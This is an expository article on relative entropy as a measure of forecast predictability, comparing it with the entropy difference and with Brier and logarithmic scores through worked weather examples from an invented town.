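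Swapping p and q usually changes the relative entropy, so it is not a true distance, although it is often described as one. For a steady barometer, D(p||q) is 0.168 bits and D(q||p), the waste from using the steady-day code on all days, is 0.222 bits. For a falling barometer, the two happen to be equal because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1. If the forecast is that rain is certain, D(p||q) is 1.737 bits and D(q||p) is infinite. Kleeman considers the asymmetry natural because learning also has a direction, from prior to posterior.

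Also unlike a distance, relative entropy can be larger for a direct change than the total for the same change made in steps. Suppose the resident sees the barometer fall, which raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7, and then sees a satellite picture that raises it to 0.9. The relative entropies of the two steps are 0.489 and 0.168 bits, which add up to 0.657 bits. The relative entropy of 0.9 against the original 0.3 is 1.146 bits.

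Relative entropy also stays the same under any one-to-one change of variable. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, p and q are densities, which give the probability per degree, and an integral replaces the sum. Five Celsius degrees cover the same range as nine Fahrenheit degrees, so converting a forecast to Fahrenheit multiplies its density by 5/9. The conversion multiplies the prior's density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio p/q. Kleeman proves in *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* that the factor also cancels when it varies along the scale. A forecast of wind speed therefore has the same relative entropy as the equivalent forecast of wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed. The entropy of a single density, however, can change with the variable. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.85 bits to it, although the uncertainty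 about the temperature is the same.

### Kleeman's measure of a prediction's utility

In 2002 Kleeman proposed relative entropy as the measure of a prediction's utility. The idea comes from Bayesian learning theory, which uses the relative entropy between posterior and prior to measure how much someone has learned from an experiment. Kleeman argues that a weather or climate prediction fits this pattern, with climatology as the prior and the model's forecast as the posterior.

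"Utility" here means an amount of information, not a benefit to any particular user. A forecast with a relative entropy of 0.489 bits might save a farmer's harvest or make no difference to anyone. The measure also depends on Kleeman's assumption of a perfect model. Without that assumption, a forecaster could raise the relative entropy by exaggerating. In the invented town, a forecaster who says 0.95 whenever the barometer falls would get 1.39 bits, almost three times as much as the reliable forecast of 0.7.

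In Kleeman's account, the prior is whatever distribution people have worked out before the new observations arrive, so it need not be climatology. Someone who has already seen the barometer falling would start from a probability of 0.7, and for that person the satellite picture provides 0.168 bits of information.

Without any prior knowledge, a person might treat every outcome as equally likely. Cover and Thomas show that for m equally likely outcomes

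D(p||q) = log₂ m − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the forecast. Since log₂ m is fixed, relative entropy then depends only on how confident the forecast is. This changes the ranking of the town's forecasts. Measured from 50/50, the 0.7 forecast after a falling barometer is worth 0.119 bits and the 0.1 forecast after a steady one is worth 0.531. Measured from climatology, the falling barometer is the more informative, because a dry day is what residents expect anyway.

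### Signal and dispersion

Forecasts of quantities such as temperature often have a roughly normal distribution, the bell curve, whose shape depends only on its mean μ and standard deviation σ. In that case the integral has a simple solution. At temperature x, the natural logarithm of p/q is

ln(σ_q/σ_p) − (x − μ_p)²/2σ_p² + (x − μ_q)²/2σ_q²

The next step is to average this over the forecast distribution. The average squared distance of x from the forecast mean is σ_p², so the middle term becomes −½. The average squared distance from the climatological mean is σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)². Collecting the terms gives the relative entropy in nats:

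D = [ln(σ_q/σ_p) + ½(σ_p²/σ_q² − 1)] + ½((μ_p − μ_q)/σ_q)²

Kleeman calls the part in square brackets the dispersion, because it depends only on the two spreads. The rest is the signal, which depends on how far the forecast shifts the mean, measured in climatological standard deviations.

In Kleeman's temperature example, the climatological prior has a mean of 14°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. A forecast of 14°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C has no signal because its mean equals the prior's. Its standard deviation is one-eighth of the prior's, so its dispersion is ln 8 + ½(1/64 − 1) = 1.587 nats, or 2.29 bits. A forecast of 8°C with a standard deviation of 4°C has no dispersion. Its mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the prior's, so its signal is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125 nats, or 1.62 bits. The table adds two more forecasts for the same place.

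| Forecast mean | Standard deviation | Dispersion (bits) | Signal (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14°C | 0.5°C | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 |
| 8°C | 4°C | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 8°C | 2°C | 0.46 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| 14°C | 8°C | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |

The eightfold narrowing yields 2.29 bits, less than log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because the forecast concentrates its probability near 14°C, where the prior's density is already highest and its code is shortest. The last row shows that dispersion is also positive when a forecast is wider than climatology. Such a forecast assigns higher probability than climatology to both unusually cold and unusually hot days.

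The signal grows with the square of the shift, so it rises quickly for extreme forecasts. In another of Kleeman's examples, the historical mean is 20°C and the forecast mean is 30°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C for both. The shift is two standard deviations and the signal is 2 nats, or 2.89 bits. At the 14°C location, a forecast with the usual spread would need to shift the mean by about 7°C to match the 2.29 bits of the very precise forecast.

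When a forecast covers several variables, such as temperatures across a continent, matrices of variances and covariances replace the single variances, and the formula still splits into signal and dispersion. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), a study of El Niño forecasts, notes that a linear change of variables, such as a change of units, affects neither part.

### Why information fades with lead time

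The two Texas temperature forecasts in Tippett and DelSole's example became almost indistinguishable in their second week as both approached climatology. As this happens, the relative entropy between each forecast and climatology falls steadily towards zero. Mathematicians can prove this for Markov processes, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current state.

Suppose that in the town, rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.65 and a dry day with probability 0.15. In the long run it still rains on 30% of days, because 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3. If it is raining today, the forecasts for the coming days are as follows.

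| Days ahead | Chance of rain | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.737 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.006 |

Cover's proof that relative entropy can never rise considers two consecutive days together. The forecast gives a probability to each pair, such as rain today and a dry day tomorrow, and so does climatology. The relative entropy of the pairs can be split in two ways:

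D(pair) = D(today) + D(tomorrow, given today)

D(pair) = D(tomorrow) + D(today, given tomorrow)

In the top line, D(tomorrow, given today) is zero because the forecast and climatology use the same probabilities for tomorrow once today's weather is fixed. These are 0.65 after rain and 0.15 after a dry day. The relative entropy of the pair is therefore D(today). In the bottom line, D(today, given tomorrow) cannot be negative because it is also a relative entropy. So D(tomorrow) is at most D(today), and the same argument applies to every later pair of days.

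In the example, D(today) is 1.737 bits and D(tomorrow) is 0.375 bits. The difference of 1.362 bits is information about today that tomorrow's weather does not preserve, because a rainy tomorrow could follow either a rainy or a dry today. Cover adds that relative entropy eventually reaches zero if the process has only one long-run distribution. Murray and Salakhutdinov (2008) point out in *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution* that relative entropy with p and q swapped never rises either.

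Entropy alone can rise and then fall as the forecast looks further ahead. In the example, the forecast's entropy is 0 today, rises to 0.998 bits two days ahead, when the chance of rain is close to one half, and then falls back towards the climatological value of 0.881 bits. Cover proves that entropy is sure to keep rising from every starting point only if all states are equally common in the long run.

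Kleeman finds that random disturbances are essential to the decline in relative entropy. In a model with no randomness, relative entropy stays constant if the calculation distinguishes every possible state. The information moves into ever finer details of the distribution, which real calculations cannot resolve, so in practice the computed value declines. Models often represent these unresolved details as random forcing, and relative entropy then strictly decreases.

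Benincasa, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes*, calculate the decline for a type of model in which variables drift back towards their average while random shocks push them away. For one variable, the relative entropy averaged over all starting states is log₂(σ_q/σ_p) bits, so it is 1 bit when the forecast's spread is half that of climatology and 0 when the spreads are equal. In such a model, forecasts with Kleeman's 0.5°C spread would have an average relative entropy of 3 bits. The forecast of 14°C has only 2.29 bits because it has no signal. Benincasa and colleagues also convert the average into a score from 0 to 1, using 1 − e^(−D), where D is the average in nats.

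They apply the method to the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical winds and storms that travels eastward over 30 to 60 days. They find the oscillation became more predictable over the twentieth century, mainly because the random forcing in the fitted models weakened.

#### When relative entropy rises

The proof applies to the whole state of a system, but forecasters often care about one part of it. Suppose the invented town has a neighbour to the west and always gets the weather that neighbour had the day before. The neighbour's weather is random, with a 30% chance of rain every day. On Monday a forecaster learns that it is raining in the western town but knows nothing about the invented town. For the invented town, Monday's forecast is the climatological 0.3, with a relative entropy of 0. Tuesday's forecast is certain rain, with a relative entropy of 1.737 bits, and Wednesday's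 is 0.3 again, with a relative entropy of 0.

The invented town's relative entropy rises from 0 on Monday to 1.737 bits on Tuesday because its weather alone is not a Markov process. Its weather on Tuesday depends on Monday's weather in the western town. The two towns together form a Markov process, so their joint relative entropy never rises. It is 1.737 bits on Monday, when the information is about the western town, still 1.737 bits on Tuesday, when the information is about the invented town, and 0 by Wednesday.

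Catt's artificial series was more predictable twelve steps ahead than six for the same reason. Each value depended partly on the one twelve steps earlier, so a forecaster with only the latest value saw only part of the state. Cover notes that combining states into broader categories can have the same effect, because the categories may hide differences that affect what happens next.

There is no general guarantee that relative entropy declines, but Kleeman reports that it does so steadily in many physical systems, provided that the chosen variables change slowly and account for most of the system's variability. Kleeman leaves open when small-scale processes can make it rise.

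### Estimating relative entropy from an ensemble

Weather models produce an ensemble, perhaps 50 temperatures for the same afternoon, rather than the distribution p itself. The simplest way to estimate relative entropy is to divide the temperature scale into bins. The share of runs in each bin gives p, the share of past days in each bin gives q, and the formula then gives the relative entropy. Analysts can also calculate the ensemble's mean and standard deviation and use the formula for normal distributions.

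Small ensembles make forecasts look too informative. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3, the same as climatology, so the true relative entropy is 0. An ensemble of ten runs will often have two, four or five rainy runs instead of three, and each of these results gives a positive relative entropy. Because relative entropy is never negative, these errors cannot cancel out. The average estimate is 0.08 bits with ten runs and 0.007 with 100. The bias grows with the number of bins. With ten equally likely temperature bins and 50 runs, a forecast identical to climatology would appear to contain about 0.13 bits. Fitting a normal curve also produces a bias, which averages about 0.16 bits for ten runs. Analysts can estimate the bias by drawing ensembles of the same size at random from climatology and calculating their relative entropy.

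*How to quantify the predictability of a chaotic system?*, a research poster from the London School of Economics, describes an experiment with the Hénon map, a simple chaotic system. Relative entropy rose when the researchers used fewer ensemble members, even though running a model fewer times cannot add information about the future.

The same sampling noise makes forecasts look worse on the logarithmic score, or ignorance, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) measured this effect by drawing smaller ensembles from one with 51 members. According to the paper, a large ensemble drawn from climatology can score better than a small ensemble from a sophisticated model simply because it is larger. The paper corrects for this by estimating the score of the distribution underlying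 the ensemble instead of the score of the forecast built from its few members.

Bins can also hide information. Kleeman notes that dividing outcomes more finely never lowers relative entropy. If the temperature example used only two bins, above and below 14°C, the very precise forecast of 14°C would give each bin a 50% chance, exactly as climatology does, and its relative entropy would drop from 2.29 bits to 0. The relative entropy of the 8°C forecast would drop from 1.62 bits to 0.65. Narrow bins reveal more of the true difference between the distributions but need more runs to fill them.

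Fitting a normal curve avoids bins but can miss the shape of the forecast. Suppose a cold front will either reach the town or miss it, and half the runs cluster around 10°C and the other half around 18°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The full ensemble has a mean of 14°C and a standard deviation of about 4°C, the same as climatology, so the formula gives a relative entropy of almost 0. The true value is about 2 bits, because the forecast practically rules out 14°C, the most likely temperature under climatology.

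Kleeman describes a compromise that uses four statistics instead of two, adding measures of how lopsided the ensemble is and how heavy its tails are. It finds the highest-entropy distribution that matches all four, so it assumes nothing else about the shape. Each added statistic can increase the relative entropy detected, but estimates of the added ones are less accurate when the ensemble is small. *A Mathematical Framework for Quantifying Predictability Through Relative Entropy* (Cai, Kleeman and Majda, 2002) extends the split into signal and dispersion to distributions that are not normal.

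The number of bins also grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten bins per variable, four variables need 10,000 bins, and Kleeman says a reliable estimate needs at least as many runs as bins. One solution is to calculate relative entropy for every small group of variables, such as every pair, and average the results. With ensembles of practical size, the groups can have at most about four variables. Cai and colleagues instead derive a lower bound for the whole system from calculations on single variables and pairs. In a simplified global weather model, Kleeman compared the small-group averages with estimates that assumed normal distributions. Across forecasts from different starting states, the two measures had a correlation of about 0.8, so they mostly agreed on which forecasts were more informative.

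## Why is reduced uncertainty not the whole of predictability?

A forecast can differ from climatology in its spread, its centre or both. Many older measures of predictability consider only the spread. One of the simplest is potential predictability:

Potential predictability = 1 − σ_p²/σ_q²

Here σ_p² is the variance of the forecast, the square of its standard deviation, and σ_q² is the variance of climatology. The result is 0 if the forecast is as wide as climatology and 1 if the forecast is certain. Kleeman's forecast of 14°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C compared with 4°C for climatology, has a potential predictability of 0.984.

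Potential predictability fails as a measure when a forecast is no narrower than climatology but is centred on an unusual value. El Niño, for example, is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and disrupts weather around the world. Suppose that an index of the sea temperature there has a long-run mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the forecast for next winter has a mean of +2 and the same variance. Potential predictability is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Yet the forecast gives an 84% chance that the index will rise above +1, which happens in only 16% of winters. Relative entropy is ½ × 2² = 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, and all of it is signal, the part that comes from the shift in the mean.

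Kleeman concedes that the similar example, a 30°C forecast where 20°C is normal, is somewhat unrealistic because a one-week forecast would usually be narrower than climatology.

### From variance to entropy

Schneider and Griffies (1999) pointed out another weakness of variance ratios in *A Conceptual Framework for Predictability Studies*. When a forecast covers several variables, the result can depend on their units. Suppose a forecast cuts the standard deviation of temperature from 4°C to 1°C but leaves the standard deviation of wind speed at 4 metres per second. An index might add the two variances, divide the forecast total by the climatological total, take the square root, and subtract it from 1. This gives 0.27. If wind speed is converted to kilometres per hour, the same forecast gets 0.03, because the wind variance, which the forecast did not reduce, now dominates both totals.

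Schneider and Griffies use entropies instead of variances. Their measure, predictive information, is the entropy difference H(q) − H(p), the amount by which the forecast reduces uncertainty. For normal distributions it is log₂(σ_q/σ_p) bits, so halving the standard deviation gives 1 bit. They also convert it into a "predictive power" between 0 and 1, the share of the typical climatological range that the forecast rules out. If temperature and wind are independent, the example forecast divides the range of one by four and leaves the other unchanged. The geometric average reduction is a factor of two, so the predictive power is 0.5 whatever the units.

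Unlike the variance ratio, entropy works for distributions of any shape. But it depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which outcomes are likely, so the entropy difference for the El Niño forecast is also 0.

A forecast can have the same mean and entropy as climatology and still differ greatly from it. Kleeman imagines a forecast that is climatology rotated by 90 degrees. For example, the east–west wind might normally have a standard deviation of 8 metres per second and the north–south wind one of 4, while tomorrow's forecast swaps these figures. The entropy difference is 0, but the relative entropy is 1.62 bits. A sailor who expected the usual winds would be badly prepared for the strong northerlies or southerlies that the forecast makes likely.

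### The same problem with rain

In the invented town, a falling barometer raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. The two outcomes have only swapped probabilities, so the uncertainty is the same, with an entropy of 0.881 bits before and after. The entropy difference is 0 even though rain has gone from unlikely to likely.

| Barometer | Days | Chance of rain | Potential predictability | Entropy difference (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) |
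|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 100 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.489 |
| Steady | 200 | 0.1 | 0.571 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| Average | 300 | 0.3 | 0.381 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The entropy difference and relative entropy rank the days in opposite orders. A steady barometer makes a resident more certain of what they already expected, so it reduces entropy a lot but changes the forecast only slightly. Potential predictability, which is calculated from the variance p(1 − p) of a yes-or-no event, ranks the days in the same order as the entropy difference. Its average, 0.381, is also the resident's Brier skill score, because a reliable forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p).

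#### Evidence that raises uncertainty

Suppose a resident sees a steady barometer and puts the chance of rain at 0.1. A satellite picture then shows a band of cloud that may or may not reach the town, and the resident raises the chance to 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy difference is −0.531 bits. The relative entropy of the new forecast against the old one is 0.737 bits.

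If we measure information by the entropy difference, the resident lost information by looking at the picture. That is hard to accept, because the resident could have ignored the picture but chose to look. The earlier forecast was more confident only because it lacked a relevant fact.

Extra uncertainty can matter a great deal in practice. At Kleeman's 14°C location, a forecast with the usual mean but a standard deviation of 8°C has an entropy difference of −1 bit. Yet it raises the chance of a day that never gets above freezing from 1 in 4,000 under climatology to 1 in 25, which is a useful warning for anyone with pipes to protect.

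Schneider and Griffies assume that no predictor should increase uncertainty above its prior level. This holds for the average they define, because evidence cannot raise entropy on average, but it does not hold for every single forecast. In *On Some Shortcomings of Shannon Entropy as a Measure of Information Content*, Petty (2018) studied satellite-style measurements of the atmosphere and found cases where entropy rose even though the measurement had clearly improved on an estimate from climatology.

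### Why the averages agree

The last row of the table shows the same average, 0.275 bits, for both entropy measures. This is no coincidence, and the proof is short. Relative entropy is the cost of coding with the prior minus the entropy of the forecast:

D(p||q) = Σ p log₂(1/q) − H(p)

Subtracting the entropy difference, H(q) − H(p), removes H(p) and leaves

D(p||q) − [H(q) − H(p)] = Σ (p − q) log₂(1/q)

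The right-hand side is positive when the forecast moves probability towards outcomes that were surprising under the prior, and negative when it moves it towards outcomes that were expected. In the town, rain is 1.222 bits more surprising than a dry day, so the gap is (p − 0.3) × 1.222 bits. The gap is +0.489 bits for a falling barometer and −0.244 bits for a steady one.

The gap disappears when we average over all the evidence that might turn up, weighting each piece by how often it occurs. The forecasts then average to the prior. For example, forecasts of 0.7 on a third of days and 0.1 on the other two thirds average to a prior of 0.3. The average of p − q is therefore zero for every outcome, which removes the gap.

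Kleeman credits this observation to DelSole's *Predictability and Information Part I*. The common average is the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, here the barometer and the rain. It is symmetric, so the day's weather carries as much information about the previous evening's barometer as the barometer does about the weather. It has been used in the field longer than either of the other measures. Kleeman reports that Leung and North proposed it in 1990 for the link between the climate's starting state and its later state, probably the first use of information theory to measure predictability in the atmosphere or ocean.

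For normal distributions, the equality holds because climatological variance is the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance of their means. If climatology has a standard deviation of 4°C and every forecast has one of 2°C, the variances are 16 and 4, so the forecast means must have a variance of 12. The average signal is then ½ × 12/16 = 0.375 nats. Dispersion contains the term ½(σ_p²/σ_q² − 1), which is −0.375 nats and cancels the average signal, leaving ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. Forecasts can be narrower than climatology on average only if their means vary, and in that sense the average entropy difference already includes the shifts that it leaves out on any one day. A forecast as wide as the El Niño one must therefore be unusual, because if every forecast were as wide as climatology, none could have a shifted mean.

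#### What the equality settles

Either measure gives the same answer for comparing two barometers, two satellites or two lead times by their average information. The choice between them matters only for questions about individual forecasts, such as whether today's is more informative than yesterday's.

Relative entropy, D, and the reduction in entropy, H(q) − H(p), both average to the mutual information, but this doesn't show which of them is the right measure of predictability. Their midpoint, ½D + ½[H(q) − H(p)], has the same mean, and so does any other weighted average of the two.

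Relative entropy and entropy difference have the same average only if the prior is the average of the forecasts. Suppose the climate changes so that the barometer falls before half of all days instead of a third, while rain still follows 70% of falling readings and 10% of steady ones. It now rains on 40% of days. If the town keeps its old prior of 0.3, the average relative entropy is 0.328 bits and the average entropy difference is 0.206. The relative entropy is the sum, up to rounding, of 0.296 bits of mutual information and 0.033 bits for the change in the overall frequency of rain from 0.3 to 0.4. DelSole and Tippett use a sum of this kind to measure total climate predictability, with mutual information for the contribution of the starting state and relative entropy for that of outside influences.

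The proof also assumes that the forecast probabilities are correct. For imperfect forecasts, *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* shows that the mutual information between forecast and outcome has upper bounds.

### Judging a single forecast

Supporters of the entropy difference can point out that it measures what remains unknown. After the barometer falls, the clerk who reports the town's weather still needs at least 0.881 bits a day, the same as before. A person who mainly wants to know how unsure to be about tomorrow does not need a measure that is positive when the probabilities are only swapped.

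The entropy difference also adds up over successive pieces of evidence. If a falling barometer raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7 and a satellite picture raises it to 0.9, the entropy differences are 0 and 0.412 bits, and the direct change from 0.3 to 0.9 also gives 0.412 bits. Relative entropy does not add up this way, so a forecaster cannot use it to divide the credit between the barometer and the satellite by addition.

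In some systems, the choice between entropy difference and relative entropy matters little. Kleeman tested the measures on Lorenz's 1963 model, a chaotic system of three equations. The entropy difference was a highly reliable guide to how relative entropy varied between forecasts, while signal and dispersion, which assume normal distributions, worked poorly.

Kleeman also considers linear models with random forcing, like those researchers have used for El Niño. In these models, all forecasts that start with the same uncertainty have the same spread at a given lead time, and so the same entropy difference, whether the ocean starts from an ordinary state or an extreme one. Relative entropy is higher for the extreme start. Experienced forecasters know that some predictions are more useful than others, and here only relative entropy reflects that.

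The entropy difference for a single forecast also depends on the choice of variable. Suppose the natural logarithm of wind speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a forecast lowers the typical speed from 8 to 4 metres per second without changing the spread of the logarithm. The entropy difference is 1 bit for wind speed, 3 bits for wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed, and 0 for the logarithm of the speed. If the forecast instead doubled the typical speed, the differences would be −1, −3 and 0 bits. Relative entropy is 1.39 bits in all six cases. This dependence is probably the most serious problem with the entropy difference, because the choice of variable has nothing to do with the weather.

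#### Data assimilation

Weather centres face the same choice of measure when they judge observations. In data assimilation, they combine new observations with an earlier forecast of the present state (the prior) to get the best estimate of that state (the posterior). Xu (2007), in *Measuring information content from observations for data assimilation*, compared relative entropy with the entropy difference and showed that relative entropy includes both the signal and the dispersion of what observations contribute, while the entropy difference reflects only the change in spread.

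Suppose an earlier forecast is 14°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, and a thermometer's error has the same standard deviation. Combining the forecast with the thermometer's reading reduces the standard deviation to 2.83°C, so the entropy difference is 0.5 bits whatever the reading. The relative entropy depends on the reading: it is 0.14 bits for a reading of 14°C, which leaves the mean unchanged, and 0.86 bits for a reading of 22°C, which moves the mean to 18°C.

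The entropy difference here does not depend on the reading, so planners can calculate it before the instrument is built. Fowler and van Leeuwen (2012), in *Measures of observation impact in non-Gaussian data assimilation*, therefore suggest using an average such as mutual information to assess new observing systems, and relative entropy to assess a particular, unrepeatable observation.

Fowler and van Leeuwen tested the measures on Lorenz's 1963 model, using 10,000 simulated states to represent what a forecaster would know and observing one of the three variables at regular intervals. When they treated every prior as normal, relative entropy and mutual information behaved similarly, and both were highest when the prior was widest. They note that Xu and colleagues had also found little difference between the measures for radar scans. The measures agreed less when calculated from the full distributions,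 some of which had two peaks. Relative entropy was higher at the seventh observation than at the ninth, although the prior was wider at the ninth. At the ninth, it ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 times the value from the normal approximation, depending on the observed value. The approximation overestimated mutual information, usually slightly.

#### Is a shift useful in itself?

One objection to relative entropy is that a forecast can differ from the prior without being useful. In Kleeman's 14°C location, the very precise forecast has the same relative entropy as a forecast of about 21°C with the usual spread, but only the precise one helps someone who must know the temperature to within a degree. Petty argues more generally that relative entropy has fewer obvious defects than the entropy difference but doesn't measure the size of the expected errors, so neither measure reliably indicates how precise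 an estimate is.

The objection holds for relative entropy, but it isn't a reason to prefer the entropy difference. A resident of the town who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% will take one every day without a barometer. A falling barometer doesn't change that, but a steady one lets the resident leave the umbrella at home, so the entropy difference ranks the two readings correctly for this person. A neighbour who takes an umbrella only when the chance is above 50% normally goes without one and changes plans only when the barometer falls, so relative entropy ranks the readings correctly for the neighbour. The readings and the probabilities are the same for both people, so no measure that uses only the prior and the posterior can rank the readings by their value to everyone.

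## How are the two measures related, and when do they disagree?

The Brier score compares a forecast with what happened, while relative entropy compares it with the prior and ignores the outcome. The logarithmic score connects them. It is the surprise of the outcome that occurred, calculated from the forecast:

L = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome. In the invented town, a resident who sees the barometer fall and says 0.7 scores 0.515 bits if it rains and 1.737 bits if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the score in 1952, two years after Brier's paper. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call it "ignorance", because it is the number of bits needed to tell the outcome to someone who has only the forecast.

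In the town clerk's coding problem, if rain occurs with frequency o and the code assumes a probability of p, a message takes H(o) + D(o||p) bits on average, so this is also the expected logarithmic score. The forecaster cannot change H(o), the entropy of the weather, and D(o||p) is zero only when p equals o. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score.

Kleeman uses relative entropy, D(p||q), to measure the information gained by moving from the prior q to the forecast p, so a large value is good. Here it measures the information lost by forecasting p when the true probability is o, which makes a large value of D(o||p) bad. Roulston and Smith point out that nobody can calculate this loss for a single real forecast, because nobody knows the true distribution of tomorrow's weather.

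### Entropy and divergence

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, uses the fact that the expected value of every strictly proper score splits in this way:

Expected score = e(o) + d(o, p)

The entropy e(o) is the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true probability o. The divergence d(o, p) is the extra penalty for forecasting p instead, and it is zero only when p equals o. For an event with two outcomes, the entropies and divergences are as follows.

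| Score | Entropy e(o) | Divergence d(o, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | o(1 − o) | (p − o)² |
| Logarithmic | Shannon entropy H(o) | relative entropy D(o‖p) |

The Brier row of the table restates the equation that proved the score proper. If we plot e(o) as a curve over all true probabilities o from 0 to 1, the expected score for a fixed forecast p is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of the scores on a rainy day and a dry day. The line touches the curve where o equals p and lies above it everywhere else, and the gap between them is the divergence. *Probabilistic forecasts* (2015) uses diagrams of this kind to illustrate the Brier and logarithmic scores as examples of Bregman divergences.

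The two scores disagree because their curves have different shapes. The Brier curve is a parabola, which bends equally at every point, while the Shannon curve bends more sharply towards 0 and 1, where it becomes vertical.

### Resolution and average relative entropy

Bröcker uses the split to extend Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. As in Murphy's version, the forecaster says p_k on a fraction w_k of occasions, and the event then happens with frequency o_k. The average score in the group is e(o_k) + d(o_k, p_k), so the average over all occasions is

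Σ w_k e(o_k) + Σ w_k d(o_k, p_k)

Now suppose that someone else always forecasts the overall frequency q. That person's average score in group k is e(o_k) + d(o_k, q). Over all occasions it is e(q), because the event happens with frequency q and the forecast is always q. Therefore

Σ w_k e(o_k) = e(q) − Σ w_k d(o_k, q)

Substituting this into the forecaster's average score gives

Average score = e(q) − Σ w_k d(o_k, q) + Σ w_k d(o_k, p_k)

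Average score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

This decomposition is Murphy's equation when we use the Brier score's entropy and divergence. For the logarithmic score, the uncertainty is H(q), the entropy of climatology, and the resolution is the average of D(o_k||q). If the forecaster is reliable, o_k equals p_k, so the resolution is the average of D(p_k||q), the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior. Averaged over many reliable forecasts, Kleeman's measure therefore equals their average improvement over climatology in logarithmic score.

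In the town, the entropy of climatology is 0.881 bits and the average relative entropy is 0.275 bits, so the resident with the barometer should score the difference, 0.606 bits. Calculating the score directly gives the same answer, because the resident averages 0.881 bits on the 100 days after a falling barometer and 0.469 bits on the other 200, which is 0.606 bits over all 300 days.

The equation also applies to a single forecast made in advance. If the chance of rain after a falling barometer really is 0.7, a resident who says 0.7 should expect a logarithmic score 0.489 bits better than one who says 0.3. This difference is the relative entropy of the forecast. The expected improvement in the Brier score is the squared distance (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16. After a steady barometer, the expected improvements are 0.168 bits and 0.04, so the falling barometer is more informative by both measures.

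These improvements appear only if the forecast probabilities are right. The overconfident neighbour's forecast of 0.9 after a falling barometer has a relative entropy of 1.146 bits from climatology, but the neighbour scores only 0.267 bits better than climatology on those days. This is the resident's improvement of 0.489 bits minus a reliability penalty of 0.222 bits.

#### Relative entropy from the forecast to the outcome

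Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen (2010) derive the same three terms differently in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*. They treat the observation as a probability distribution that assigns 1 to what happened and 0 to everything else. The relative entropy of this distribution from the forecast has only one nonzero term, 1 × log₂(1/p), which is the logarithmic score. The score on a single day is therefore a relative entropy, with the forecast as the prior and the outcome as the posterior.

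On this view, people learn about tomorrow's weather first from the forecast and then from the outcome. If it rains, a forecast of 0.7 has already supplied 1.222 of the 1.737 bits that someone who knew only climatology had to learn. If it stays dry, the forecast has supplied −1.222 bits, because it made the outcome more surprising. The values 1.222 and −1.222 are the weights of evidence between the resident and the official, and their average, weighted by the forecast probabilities, is 0.489 bits.

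#### Reliable forecasters with different information

Bröcker also shows that if two forecasters are reliable and one has all the information behind the other's forecasts, the better-informed one has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. The choice of score therefore cannot reverse their order. This applies, for example, when one resident has exact pressure readings and another knows only whether the pressure is "falling" or "steady". Bröcker adds that when neither forecaster has all of the other's information, the order plausibly depends on the score.

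Suppose a second resident of the town ignores the barometer and looks at a satellite picture. The picture shows clear skies before 130 days, all of them dry, and cloud before the other 170, 90 of them rainy. The resident forecasts a 0 probability of rain after a clear picture and 0.53 after a cloudy one, and these forecasts are perfectly reliable. Their Brier score is 0.141, worse than the barometer's 0.130, but their logarithmic score is 0.565 bits, better than the barometer's 0.606. The two measures disagree because the logarithmic score gives more credit for ruling out rain completely on 130 days.

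### Small differences

When two probabilities are close together, relative entropy is nearly proportional to the squared distance. *Who has the best probabilities?* explains why with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a point. At the true probability the line touches the entropy curve, so for a nearby forecast the gap depends mainly on how sharply the curve bends. The penalty is about half the squared difference times the size of the curve's second derivative. For the Brier score the second derivative has a size of 2 everywhere, which gives exactly (p − o)². For Shannon entropy in bits, it is 1/(ln 2 × o(1 − o)). The same approximation for a forecast p and a prior q is

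D(p||q) ≈ (p − q)² / (2 ln 2 × q(1 − q))

If a forecast raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.35, the formula gives 0.0086 bits and the exact value is 0.0083. The formula is less accurate for larger changes. It gives 0.550 bits instead of 0.489 for the town's falling barometer, and 0.137 instead of 0.168 for the steady one.

For a reliable forecaster, the average of (p − q)² divided by q(1 − q) is the Brier skill score. The average relative entropy of modest forecasts is therefore about 0.72 bits times their Brier skill score. The resident's score is 0.381, so the approximation gives 0.275 bits. This matches the exact figure to three decimal places only because the errors for the two barometer readings happen to cancel.

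The formula also shows where the two measures differ. A rise in probability from 50% to 51% and a rise from 1% to 2% have the same squared distance, 0.0001, but the relative entropy is 0.0003 bits for the first and 0.0056 bits for the second, about 20 times as much.

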